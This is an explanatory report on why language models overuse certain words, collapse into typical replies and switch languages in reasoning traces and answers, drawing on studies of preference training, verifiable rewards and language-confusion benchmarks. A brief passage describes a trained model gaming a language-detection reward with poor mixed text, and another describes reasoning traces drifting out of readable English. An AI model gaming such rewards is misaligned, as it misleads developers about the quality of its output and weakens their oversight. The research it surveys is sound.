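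| Word | Abstracts in the PubMed database | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.3 | 183 | 23 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 163 | 316 |
| underscores | 4.9 | 60 | 1,049 |
| boasts | 0.2 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

The words a chatbot overuses can evidently change between versions. "Delves" was 87% rarer in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5, while "underscores" was 17 times as common. Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI may have intervened or that raters may have reacted to the overuse. But they warn that the difference could come from their method, since GPT-4o mini worked from summaries that GPT-3.5 had written.

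The words were also much rarer in news texts, Wikipedia and physics and mathematics papers than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so pretraining is an unlikely source. Juzek and Ward then compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with only pretraining and one that had also been fine-tuned on example replies and trained on ratings. For the first version, human abstracts and ChatGPT's abstracts were about equally hard to predict, with scores of 1.62 and 1.63 on a measure of surprise per word. For the second, ChatGPT's were easier to predict, at 0.89 compared with 1.05 for the human ones. The later training apparently moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the example replies from that of the ratings.

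Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. The 607 usable ratings showed no significant preference overall. Participants disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they associated the word with chatbots. The test also had a flaw, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to work particular words into the text, which may have made the abstracts with those words worse.

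Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with a better design. They first had versions of Llama 3.2 from before and after the later training stages continue thousands of abstracts, to see which words those stages had promoted. "Nuanced" rose the most, from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then had the later version write 500 variants of each of 50 abstracts, and picked 30 pairs of similar length that differed greatly in how many of the promoted words they contained. This time they recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. After excluding 187, mostly for failing attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the promoted words 52.4% of the time.

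A preference this small could still matter. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.096. With a beta of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the word-heavy version by 2.6. Juzek and Ward likewise argue that raters' preferences for certain words may be too slight to notice but become entrenched at scale.

The result is less certain than its reported significance suggests. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but the significance they report for it is relative to a preference of 0%, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. By their figures, the estimate is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which would not normally count as significant.

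The preference also does not match the words that training promoted most. In pairs where the word-heavy version contained "nuanced", participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. They may have recognised "nuanced" as a chatbot's word, as they seem to have done with "delve". If so, raters who worked before these words became notorious might have liked them. Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern only after the experiment. They had removed texts containing "delve" and the other 20 words from their first study, so neither experiment shows that raters like "delve".

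### Is "delve" regional English?

One popular explanation for ChatGPT's use of "delve", which Juzek and Ward attribute to the journalist Alex Hern, is that the word is more common in varieties such as Nigerian English, and that raters who speak them passed it on to the chatbot. If this were true, it would closely parallel the Croatian story, because a regional habit among raters would have changed how a chatbot writes for everyone.

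Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many countries, and found no sign that the 21 words are especially common in any one variety. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because most national collections contain about a million words, and "delve" occurs one to four times per million words in the larger collections they examined. Even if Nigerians used it twice as often as Britons, the counts might be four and two, too few to detect a difference.

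The later experiment doesn't settle the question either. About 90% of its participants came from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, so it had no British or American group for comparison. Juzek and Ward offer two other explanations. Raters tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived, so the raters may have passed on the habits of their generation. Or people anywhere may treat certain words as a sign of quality when they skim unfamiliar text under time pressure.

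### Why would raters reward familiar wording?

In both the "delve" and goblin cases, a model repeats the same wording too often. Mode collapse is a broader loss of variety, in which a model gives a narrow set of typical replies although many others would be just as good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of it to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar, predictable text. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily read statements as truer.

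To look for this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for the correctness and the overall helpfulness of each reply. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then measured how predictable each reply was to two models that had only gone through pretraining, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more predictable reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They describe the reward as

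$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $q$ is the reply's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to typicality. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a margin of 0.07. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum with a KL penalty gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

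Any positive $\alpha$ makes the exponent greater than 1, which favours replies that were already likely. Suppose a model has three equally good ways to begin a story, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become about 66%, 24% and 11%. If $\alpha$ is 0.57 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and the probability of the first opening rises to about 97%.

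That last calculation overstates the bias for long replies. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average predictability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. For replies of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total, which lowers the exponent from 6.7 to 1.06. The bias would still matter, but the figure of 0.57 does not directly give its strength.

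Equally correct replies can also differ in quality. A predictable reply may be clearer or better organised, so raters may have had good reason to find it more helpful. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. The measured weight may therefore combine a bias towards the familiar with a reasonable dislike of bad writing.

The evidence that preference training passes on raters' existing biases is better. In *BA-DPO* (2026), 60 simulated raters with known biases compared replies, some signed with names that suggest a gender or race. The starting model used each group of names equally often, so any imbalance after training must have come from the preferences. The trained models picked up the bias in every setting tested. The same happened with real raters' preferences for length and formatting in a dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227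 people. A reply's language, like a signature, is easy to recognise, so training might pass on a shared bias against a language in the same way.

Typicality bias is a plausible reason for a drift towards American English but a poor one for the loss of Croatian. Suppose a prompt contains no regional clues and the model writes "color" 80% of the time and "colour" 20%. If the bias sharpens these probabilities with an exponent of 2, the American spelling rises to 94%. For a Croatian prompt, however, the typical reply is in Croatian, so the same bias should make a switch to English less likely. Zhang and colleagues did not test either effect.

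They did measure variety at successive stages of training, by having Tulu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 70B, continue poems. They defined variety as 100% minus the average similarity between continuations. It fell from 45.4% before any fine-tuning to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples, and to 10.8% after preference training. Preference training cut the remaining variety by about half, as typicality bias would predict, but most of the total loss came during supervised fine-tuning.

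Not all other models follow this pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning can raise or lower variety depending on the model and the data, and that some models' output is more varied than the text it should resemble. A verbal tic alone therefore doesn't show which training stage caused it.

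Names in fiction are an example of mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues asked for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye" and printed three of the results. All three continue with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that "Elara" is typical of Google's Gemma models, while other models favour "Elias".

Preference training made the other names and plots less likely, but the model can still produce them. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five replies with a probability for each, the variety of the preference-trained model's poems rose from 10.8% to about 30%, roughly two-thirds of its original level. The gain may not come from the probabilities, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method does about as well as simply asking for many answers, or slightly worse.

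### Why does ChatGPT offer to catch people in Chinese?

*ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese* (Wilkins) summarises a 2026 *Wired* report that ChatGPT keeps telling Chinese users "我会稳稳地接住你", literally "I will catch you steadily". The phrase means that the speaker is willing to talk about someone's feelings, but ChatGPT uses it so often that Chinese users have made memes of the chatbot as a giant airbag that breaks people's falls. ChatGPT also habitually uses "砍一刀", roughly "slash the price", a slogan of the shopping platform Pinduoduo.

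The report gives two explanations: mode collapse, with raters unknowingly favouring familiar phrases, and translation. According to Index.vn, English speakers say "I've got you" to offer support, but a literal Chinese version is longer and less natural. Chinese linguists also say that ChatGPT's Chinese mirrors English sentence structures, for example by using too many prepositions.

The translation theory explains the wording better. Typicality bias favours phrases that people already find familiar, so it shouldn't make a model adopt one that Chinese speakers find unnatural. But an awkward translation could enter through fine-tuning examples or what the model learned from English, and a reward for sounding supportive could then make it common. Translation from English can't explain the Pinduoduo slogan, which must come from Chinese text, so the two phrases may have different origins.

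Neither summary covers how often the phrase appears or when it became common, and OpenAI has not published an investigation like the one into goblins. Index.vn reports that OpenAI released a sample image of one of its researchers looking disappointed that the AI had learned the phrase, so the company knows about it. A programmer in Chongqing got the line from ChatGPT while asking it to write code for a parody project, but the project's name, "Catch", may have prompted the reply.

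Even a fair rater could reinforce this habit. Max Spero, who heads a company that detects AI writing, told *Wired* that developers have no way to tell a model that a good phrase stops being good after ten uses. A rater who sees "I will catch you steadily" once may find it kind and press thumbs-up. If the reward model learns to score the phrase slightly higher, training will favour it in every conversation where it fits, and no single vote will show that people are tired of it.

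## Why do reasoning models switch language while they work?

In January 2025, users of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, noticed Chinese text in the display of its reasoning. One user, quoted in Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?*, had exchanged at least five messages with the model, none in Chinese. According to Fudzilla's *OpenAI thinks in different languages* (2025), users also saw Persian and other languages after asking questions in English.

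Thumbs feedback is an unlikely cause, since users rarely see the full reasoning trace. Most commentators looked to the training data instead. Clement Delangue, head of the AI platform Hugging Face, pointed out that the datasets for such models contain a lot of Chinese characters. Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind suspected outside labelling companies, which AI developers pay for expert-level reasoning data. If people in China wrote worked solutions partly in Chinese, o1 could have learned to do the same. As in the Croatian story, workers would have passed on a habit, but through examples rather than votes.

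Others thought that Chinese might be more efficient. Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* (2025) quotes a bilingual speaker who prefers doing maths in Chinese because each digit is a single syllable. But models process tokens, not syllables, and English sometimes needs fewer of them. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "undefined", which is one token where the Chinese equivalents take two. According to TechSpot, the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial told TechCrunch that, to a model, different languages are "all just text".

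Nobody outside OpenAI could test these ideas. OpenAI did not immediately give Gizmodo an explanation, and it is unclear whether the company has given one since. It is also unclear how much of the trace users saw. If they saw a summary, the Chinese could have come from the summarising step. Other developers have published enough about their models to show how such switching can arise.

### What holds the language of a trace in place?

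Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers. In a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and rewards the model if they match. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a reasoning trace that leads to the right answer earns the same reward whether it is in Korean, English or a mixture of both.

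The reward can still favour one language indirectly. A common training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek-AI (2025) used in *DeepSeek-R1*. The model writes a group of replies to the same problem, and each reply's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a model writes 16 replies, the group size DeepSeek used, to a problem in Korean. Fourteen have Korean traces, and five of those reach the right answer. The other two have English traces, and both are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the English traces get an average advantage of 1.13 and the Korean ones -0.16. The update makes English more likely, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

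The English traces did lead to more right answers, so this reward is accurate, unlike the reward model in the Croatian example. Better reward data would therefore not prevent the shift.

However, the formula for the optimum with a KL penalty predicts only a small shift. A correct Korean trace gets the same reward as a correct English one, so the ideal model would keep producing correct traces in both languages. If 1% of traces started out in English, and 70% of English traces and 40% of Korean traces were correct, the English share would rise to only 1.7%, even with a very small beta.

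Real training can't adjust each trace separately, because every update changes parameters that the model uses for all problems. Updates therefore reinforce whatever the correct traces have in common. Reinforcing a habit of writing in English is probably easier than improving arithmetic in Korean.

### Language drift before reasoning models

Researchers had seen reward training change a model's language from ordinary English well before o1. Lewis and colleagues (2017) trained two programs to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. When they updated both programs at once, the dialogue diverged from human language. They prevented this by updating only one program and keeping its partner fixed as a model that imitated human negotiators.

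Lee and colleagues (2019) had one program translate French into English and a second translate that English into German, and rewarded the pair for good German. The English drifted because the reward depended only on the German. Rewarding fluent English kept the sentences natural but did not fully preserve their meaning. Rewarding fluency and also tying the English to pictures of what it described worked better.

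Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, saw the same effect in reasoning models as a sign that reinforcement learning had worked properly. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* quotes him as saying this happens when models "cease to speak English in their chain of thought". The post describes the odd language of o3, a successor to o1, as a new type of over-optimisation that makes models worse at explaining themselves but no worse at their tasks. By the definition used for reward models, this is over-optimisation only if the developer also wants a readable chain of thought.

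### What did DeepSeek find?

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, without supervised fine-tuning. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for marking where its reasoning began and ended. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

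R1-Zero mixed languages without learning from example solutions in fine-tuning, so labelling staff aren't needed to explain such mixing. DeepSeek suspects the cause is the pretraining text, which was mostly Chinese and English. Labelling staff could still be the cause in o1, whose training may have been different.

For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language-consistency reward, which is the share of the trace's words that are in the target language:

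$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

DeepSeek added this number directly to the other rewards. A trace with one foreign word in a hundred therefore loses 0.01 points, while a trace entirely in the wrong language loses a full point. If a correct answer is also worth 1 point, a wrong answer with a trace in the right language scores the same as a correct answer with a trace in the wrong language, so the reward could reduce accuracy.

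To test how the language reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without it. Language consistency in the traces gradually declined without the reward and remained stable with it. With the reward, math results were comparable but coding results were slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people find the traces more readable. It did not report the same comparison for R1 itself, so the effect on the full-size model's performance is uncertain.

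Li and colleagues tested several models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. The table shows how often the models switched language on the Chinese version.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Problems with a switch | Text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Example replies and ratings | 8.8% | 0.23% |
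| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes verifiable rewards | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes verifiable rewards | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Example replies and ratings | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards only | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Verifiable rewards, plus examples, ratings and the language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

Models trained on example replies and ratings switched least. Li and colleagues argue that this training suppresses mixing because people write each example in a single language and prefer replies that stick to one. This is the opposite of the Croatian story, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of the examples.

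Contrary to DeepSeek's account, R1-Zero switched on fewer problems than R1. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the most probable next token, while DeepSeek drew tokens at random according to their probabilities. However, R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its text outside Chinese, so it seems to have switched less often but stayed in the other language longer.

The released models differ in more than their final stage of training, so Li and colleagues also examined one small model, Tina, at successive points during reinforcement learning. Tina mixed languages more as training progressed. Among replies to the same problem, mixed-language replies were correct more often than single-language ones, so they would have had higher advantages.

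Almost all the switching was from Chinese to English. QwQ-32B-Preview switched on 77.4% of the Chinese problems but only 0.6% of the English ones. The o1 users reported the rarer switch, from English to Chinese. Even a rate of 0.6% would lead to many screenshots from a widely used model, so their posts don't show that o1 did this often.

### How far can the drift go?

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) uses the term *cross-lingual collapse* for a more extreme shift, in which a model's traces revert to the main language of its pretraining while its accuracy rises. The experiments used three small models: OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion). OLMo's pretraining text was mostly English, while the other two had more multilingual training. The researchers trained each model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, translated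 into one of five languages.

The table shows the share of words in the problem's language before and after training, leaving out formulas.

| Language | OLMo 2 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 75.8% → 0.3% | 95.5% → 94.1% | 92.3% → 92.9% |
| Japanese | 86.2% → 2.3% | 97.0% → 96.4% | 96.5% → 95.8% |
| Korean | 93.7% → 14.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% | 96.7% → 94.3% |
| Thai | 81.7% → 1.4% | 94.2% → 84.1% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
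| Ukrainian | 75.8% → 0.3% | 82.9% → 0.3% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

OLMo collapsed in every language. Llama collapsed only in Ukrainian and Qwen only in Thai, so little training text in a language seems to raise the risk of collapse but not guarantee it. The seven runs that collapsed gained between 17 and 45 percentage points in accuracy, while the other eight gained between 1 and 16. Part of this difference comes from OLMo's low starting accuracy, which left it more room to improve. For example, it solved only 2.5% of the Thai problems before training.

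In the Ukrainian run with Llama, the share of Ukrainian words plummeted between training steps 100 and 250, while accuracy rose sharply. So even without any votes, a gradual change in the model's probabilities can look like a sudden loss of a language, as in the Croatian story.

Harder problems made a collapse more likely. After 2,000 steps on the arithmetic problems alone, Qwen still wrote 94% of its words in Korean. When the researchers added harder mathematics, that share fell to 14.5%. As with the goblins, a reward on one kind of task affected others. On a Korean test of general knowledge, the model trained on harder problems wrote 23.4% of its words in Korean but was slightly more accurate, at 33.4%. The model trained only on arithmetic wrote 71.6% in Korean and scored 31.5%.

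A further experiment supports the explanation that training can reinforce English only after the model happens to produce some. The researchers excluded unlikely tokens from Llama's replies during training, leaving only the most probable ones that together made up 80% of the probability. Llama then kept 81.9% of its words in Ukrainian, and its accuracy still rose from 53.8% to 64.2%, compared with 70.9% in the run that collapsed. But on the harder MATH500 problems it hardly improved, from 35.6% to 35.8%, while the collapsed version reached 47.6%. English may therefore have mattered much more for the harder problems. But excluding unlikely tokens also makes the model try fewer ways of solving a problem, which could explain part of the gap in accuracy.

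### Does mixing languages help a model reason?

A reasoning model may switch languages because the other language suits the problem better, or it may switch by mistake. Li and colleagues tried to find out which by preventing QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English tokens in its answers to Chinese problems. The restriction lowered the model's accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 percentage points but raised it on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam.

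The opposite results suggest that the restriction does not simply disrupt the model. Gaokao problems probably appear mostly in Chinese in the pretraining text, so the model may reason better about them in Chinese, but it often switched to English. Apparently, mixing languages was a general habit that helped on average, and the model did it whether or not it suited the problem.

In the traces, the model sometimes replaced a single word with a shorter or more precise one from another language, such as "undefined", or used an English technical term such as "polynomial long division". It also switched to follow a set formula, such as writing "Final Answer" at the end of a Chinese solution. When it got stuck, it sometimes moved entirely into English, but often still failed to solve the problem.

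Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help or harm the solution. Using it to decide when the model should switch raised accuracy by 2.92 points. So some switches are useful, but the model does not always switch at the right times on its own.

*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from more than 80,000 reasoning traces. Correct answers were more common when the trace was mostly in English, when switches preserved the meaning, and when the languages were more evenly mixed. Wrong answers were more common when the model switched often. Difficulty may explain part of these correlations, since hard problems lead to longer traces with more switches and also to more mistakes. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found more mixing on harder tasks, and most of all when the question was in neither English nor Chinese.

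*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) provides more direct evidence for an advantage of English. The researchers translated reasoning traces from Swahili or Telugu into English and inserted them into the model's work on problems in other languages. The model usually answered more accurately than with the original traces. The content was supposed to be the same, so models seem to make better use of reasoning in English, although the translation may also have made unclear passages clearer.

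### How much accuracy does the user's language cost?

Estimates of the accuracy lost vary widely, mostly because some researchers force a finished model to reason in another language while others train it to do so. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found that controlling the language of the reasoning trace lowered accuracy. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) put the largest drops in that work at ten points or more, and note that it used little or no training in those languages.

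Dobler and colleagues trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters for 500 steps each, in 11 languages. They rewarded reasoning in English in one version and in the language of the problem in the other. Reasoning in English scored only 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points higher on average, depending on the model. The gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese or Japanese. The smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, had gaps of more than 10 points on easy mathematics in some languages, including Spanish.

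They gave the language reward only when the answer was right, so a model could not make up for a wrong answer by writing in the right language. DeepSeek's reward had no such condition. This difference could partly explain the small gap, although the experiment did not compare the two designs.

The averages probably understate the downside for the languages that models handle worst. Since a reward can't reinforce what a model never does, Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in a language only if at least 2.5% of the model's traces were already in that language. For most of the Qwen3 models that had already gone through later training, only Chinese met this condition.

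*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) found that a language-consistency reward lowered accuracy, especially in languages with little training text. The researchers also tried starting each reasoning trace with a word in the user's language, such as "D'accord," for French. The traces then always stayed in the user's language for ten languages, with Swahili the exception, and accuracy fell only slightly.

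A language reward is also a proxy that training can exploit. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, a training method with one reward based on a program that detects the main language of a whole response and another from a stronger model that judges the reasoning. The trained model often wrote poor text in the target language, mixed with many Chinese and English words, but used enough of the target language to pass the language check. DeepSeek's reward, which measures the share of words in the target language, would register each foreign word, though a model could still raise its score by padding the trace with target-language words.

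### When does the switch reach the reply?

A reader who only wants the answer may not mind if the model reasons in English. But the program that grades a mathematics answer often checks only the final number, so it doesn't penalize a reply in the wrong language either. Other training has to keep the reply in the right language. For R1, DeepSeek also used a reward model for helpfulness, which scored only the final summary that users read. Even so, the company warns that R1 may both reason and reply in English when the question is in a language other than English or Chinese.

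Shafique and Marchisio (*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026) checked the language of the reasoning trace and the answer separately. They gave models math problems in eight languages at four levels of difficulty and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. On the hardest problems, four of the five reasoning models gave more than 10% of their answers in the wrong language in at least six of the eight languages. Of the three models without reasoning traces, two gave more than 90% of their answers in the right language in all eight languages, and the third did so in seven.

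The Phi-4-mini family allows a closer comparison because it includes both an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model. The chat model fell below 90% in one language, and the reasoning model did so in six. This suggests that training for reasoning weakened the model's tendency to reply in the user's language.

The switch was sometimes abrupt. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 98.1% of the easiest Bengali problems in Bengali, but only 0.5% of those at the next level. The share of its reasoning traces in Bengali fell from 97.9% to 1.6%. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9%, although the problems were harder. In Swahili, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7% as the model stopped using the language. A user who tested this model only with simple questions would wrongly conclude that it also replies reliably in Bengali or Swahili to harder ones.

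DeepSeek made this model by fine-tuning a Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, including solutions from a model trained with verifiable rewards, so any effect of the reward was indirect. The mathematics examples were mostly in Chinese and English, and DeepSeek had filtered out traces that mixed languages. The model could have learned from these examples to solve hard problems in English or Chinese, much as later versions of ChatGPT may have learned to mention goblins from earlier ones.

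The trace and the reply can also be in different languages. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the largest reasoning model in the test, never reasoned in Arabic on Arabic problems of any difficulty. Yet for all eight languages, more than 90% of its answers were in the right language, even on the hardest problems. A user would see a normal Arabic reply, but an Arabic speaker who wanted to check the reasoning might not be able to read it.

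These results show that some recent open models still switch languages, but they don't show how often the leading commercial models do. Outsiders can test commercial models' replies in the same way, but they usually can't test the full reasoning traces.

Reasoning training could also make a chatbot stop replying in Croatian, even if no Croatian user had voted on its answers. If that were the cause, English replies should be most common on hard mathematics and science questions, while small talk stayed in Croatian. A penalty learned from harsh votes would affect small talk too. Ciklopea's account leaves out what the Croatian users asked about, so we can't use it to tell the two causes apart.

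## What makes a chatbot answer in the wrong language when no reward is at fault?

A chatbot can answer in the wrong language even if no rating or reward favoured that language. The cause may be its training text, the example replies used in fine-tuning, the random choice of each word, or the software around the model. Researchers have measured several of these effects directly, but nobody has directly measured the effect of users' votes.

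### How do researchers measure language confusion?

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* and built a test for it, the Language Confusion Benchmark. Its 7,100 prompts cover 15 languages, but not Croatian or Serbian. In the monolingual part, the prompt and the expected reply are in the same language. In the cross-lingual part, an English prompt asks for a reply in another language, for example by adding "Respond in French".

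A program identifies the language of each line in a reply, and a second check looks for stray words. In languages with a non-Latin script, such as Korean or Arabic, the second check searches for English words. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, it searches only for characters from other scripts, so it misses an English word in a German reply.

The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of replies in which every line is in the right language. The word-level pass rate (WPR) is the share of those replies that also contain no stray words:

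$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}$$

$R$ is the set of all replies, $E_L$ the replies with a wrong line, and $E_W$ the replies with a wrong word.

Suppose a model answers ten Korean prompts. Two replies are entirely in English, one has an English paragraph, one is in Korean except for the word "yard", and six are correct. Seven replies pass the line check, so the LPR is 70%. Six of those seven also pass the word check, so the WPR is 86%.

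The WPR can be misleading by itself. If only one of 100 replies to Arabic prompts is in Arabic, and that reply contains no English words, the WPR is 100%. Marchisio and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is 2% in the Arabic case and 77% in the Korean one.

Other papers use the same names for different measures. In *TLPO* (2026), the word pass rate is the share of all words that are in the right script. If each of the ten Korean replies had 50 words and the English paragraph had 20, that rate would be 76%.

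### How common is it?

The table shows the average LPR for some of the models that Marchisio and colleagues tested in 2024. The researchers worked at Cohere, which makes Command R.

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.1% | 89.8% |
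| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |

When prompted in languages other than English, Llama 3 answered at least partly in the wrong language most of the time, usually in English. Its successor almost never did. OpenAI's models passed the monolingual test at least 94% of the time in every language, with the lowest score going to GPT-4o in Indonesian. Other good models also did worst or nearly worst in Indonesian, possibly because the detection program misidentifies some of it as Malay, a closely related language.

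Complex prompts caused more errors. GPT-4o's cross-lingual LPR was about 97% on simple prompts but 82% on complex ones. The complex prompts were also much longer, but Marchisio and colleagues found no clear relationship between length and errors.

*Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on translating English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. It used only sentences whose reference translation contains no Latin letters, and counted how many of the models' translations had at least one stray character.

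| Model | Stray Chinese or Japanese | Stray Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 0.14% | 0.57% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Grok 4 | 0.18% | 1.21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

These models date from 2025, and their successors may have different error rates, though not necessarily lower ones, since DeepSeek V3.1 made more errors of both kinds than the earlier V3-0324. Some of the counted errors may be acceptable, because a translator could reasonably leave a name in Latin letters where the reference translation does not.

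Small error rates add up in long replies, as they do with American spellings. At 0.67% per sentence, about 13% of 20-sentence replies would contain stray Latin letters if the errors were independent. Rates can also be much higher on other tasks, as the tests of reasoning models on hard mathematics showed.

### What did preference tuning change?

Marchisio and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. They measured line-level pass rate (LPR), the percentage of responses with every line in the right language. In six languages, including Arabic, Korean and Chinese, Llama 2's average LPR fell from 98.5% to 6.0%, while Command R's rose from 85.9% to 99.6%. Later training can therefore make a model either less or more likely to answer in the user's language.

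To separate the effects of example replies from those of ratings, researchers trained the base version of Command R in stages and tested it after each one. The table gives the monolingual results.

| Training stage | LPR | WPR |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2% | 98.7% |
| English examples | 77.8% | 96.2% |
| English examples, then English preferences | 74.3% | 90.9% |
| Multilingual examples | 98.3% | 95.5% |
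| Multilingual examples, then multilingual preferences | 98.9% | 93.4% |

With English-only data, most of the fall in the LPR happened during training on examples, before preference tuning. A multilingual set of examples prevented the fall, although 90% of it was in English. In the cross-lingual test, preference tuning raised the LPR from about 78% to 86% with English data and to 89% with multilingual data.

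Preference tuning also made stray words more common, even when half the preference data was multilingual. Marchisio and colleagues hypothesize that this may happen even if no rater preferred the stray words. Other researchers have found that Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, can make both the preferred and the rejected replies less likely. The lost probability has to go to text outside the training data, which could include words from other languages.

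### What happens at the wrong word?

A switch to the wrong language begins at a single token, which researchers call the confusion point. Whether the wrong token appears there depends on its probability and on how the software chooses among the candidates. Many systems use nucleus sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, then draws one of them at random. Another setting, temperature, makes the probabilities more even when high and favours the most likely tokens when low.

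Marchisio and colleagues illustrate this with the words "the quick brown". At a temperature of 1, their imaginary model gives "fox" 36.5%, "dog" 21.0%, "cube" 15.6% and the Chinese word for fox 14.1%. All four words are needed to reach 75%, so the software picks the Chinese word about 16% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the three English words alone exceed 75%, so the software can no longer pick the Chinese word.

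Real models show a similar effect. When Marchisio and colleagues raised Command R's temperature from 0.3 to 1, its word-level pass rate (WPR) on languages with their own script fell from 96.3% to 86.5%. The switches happened mostly where the model was unsure how to continue. At the nine switches found in 15 Chinese replies, it had an average of 3.6 candidates for the next token, compared with 1.6 elsewhere.

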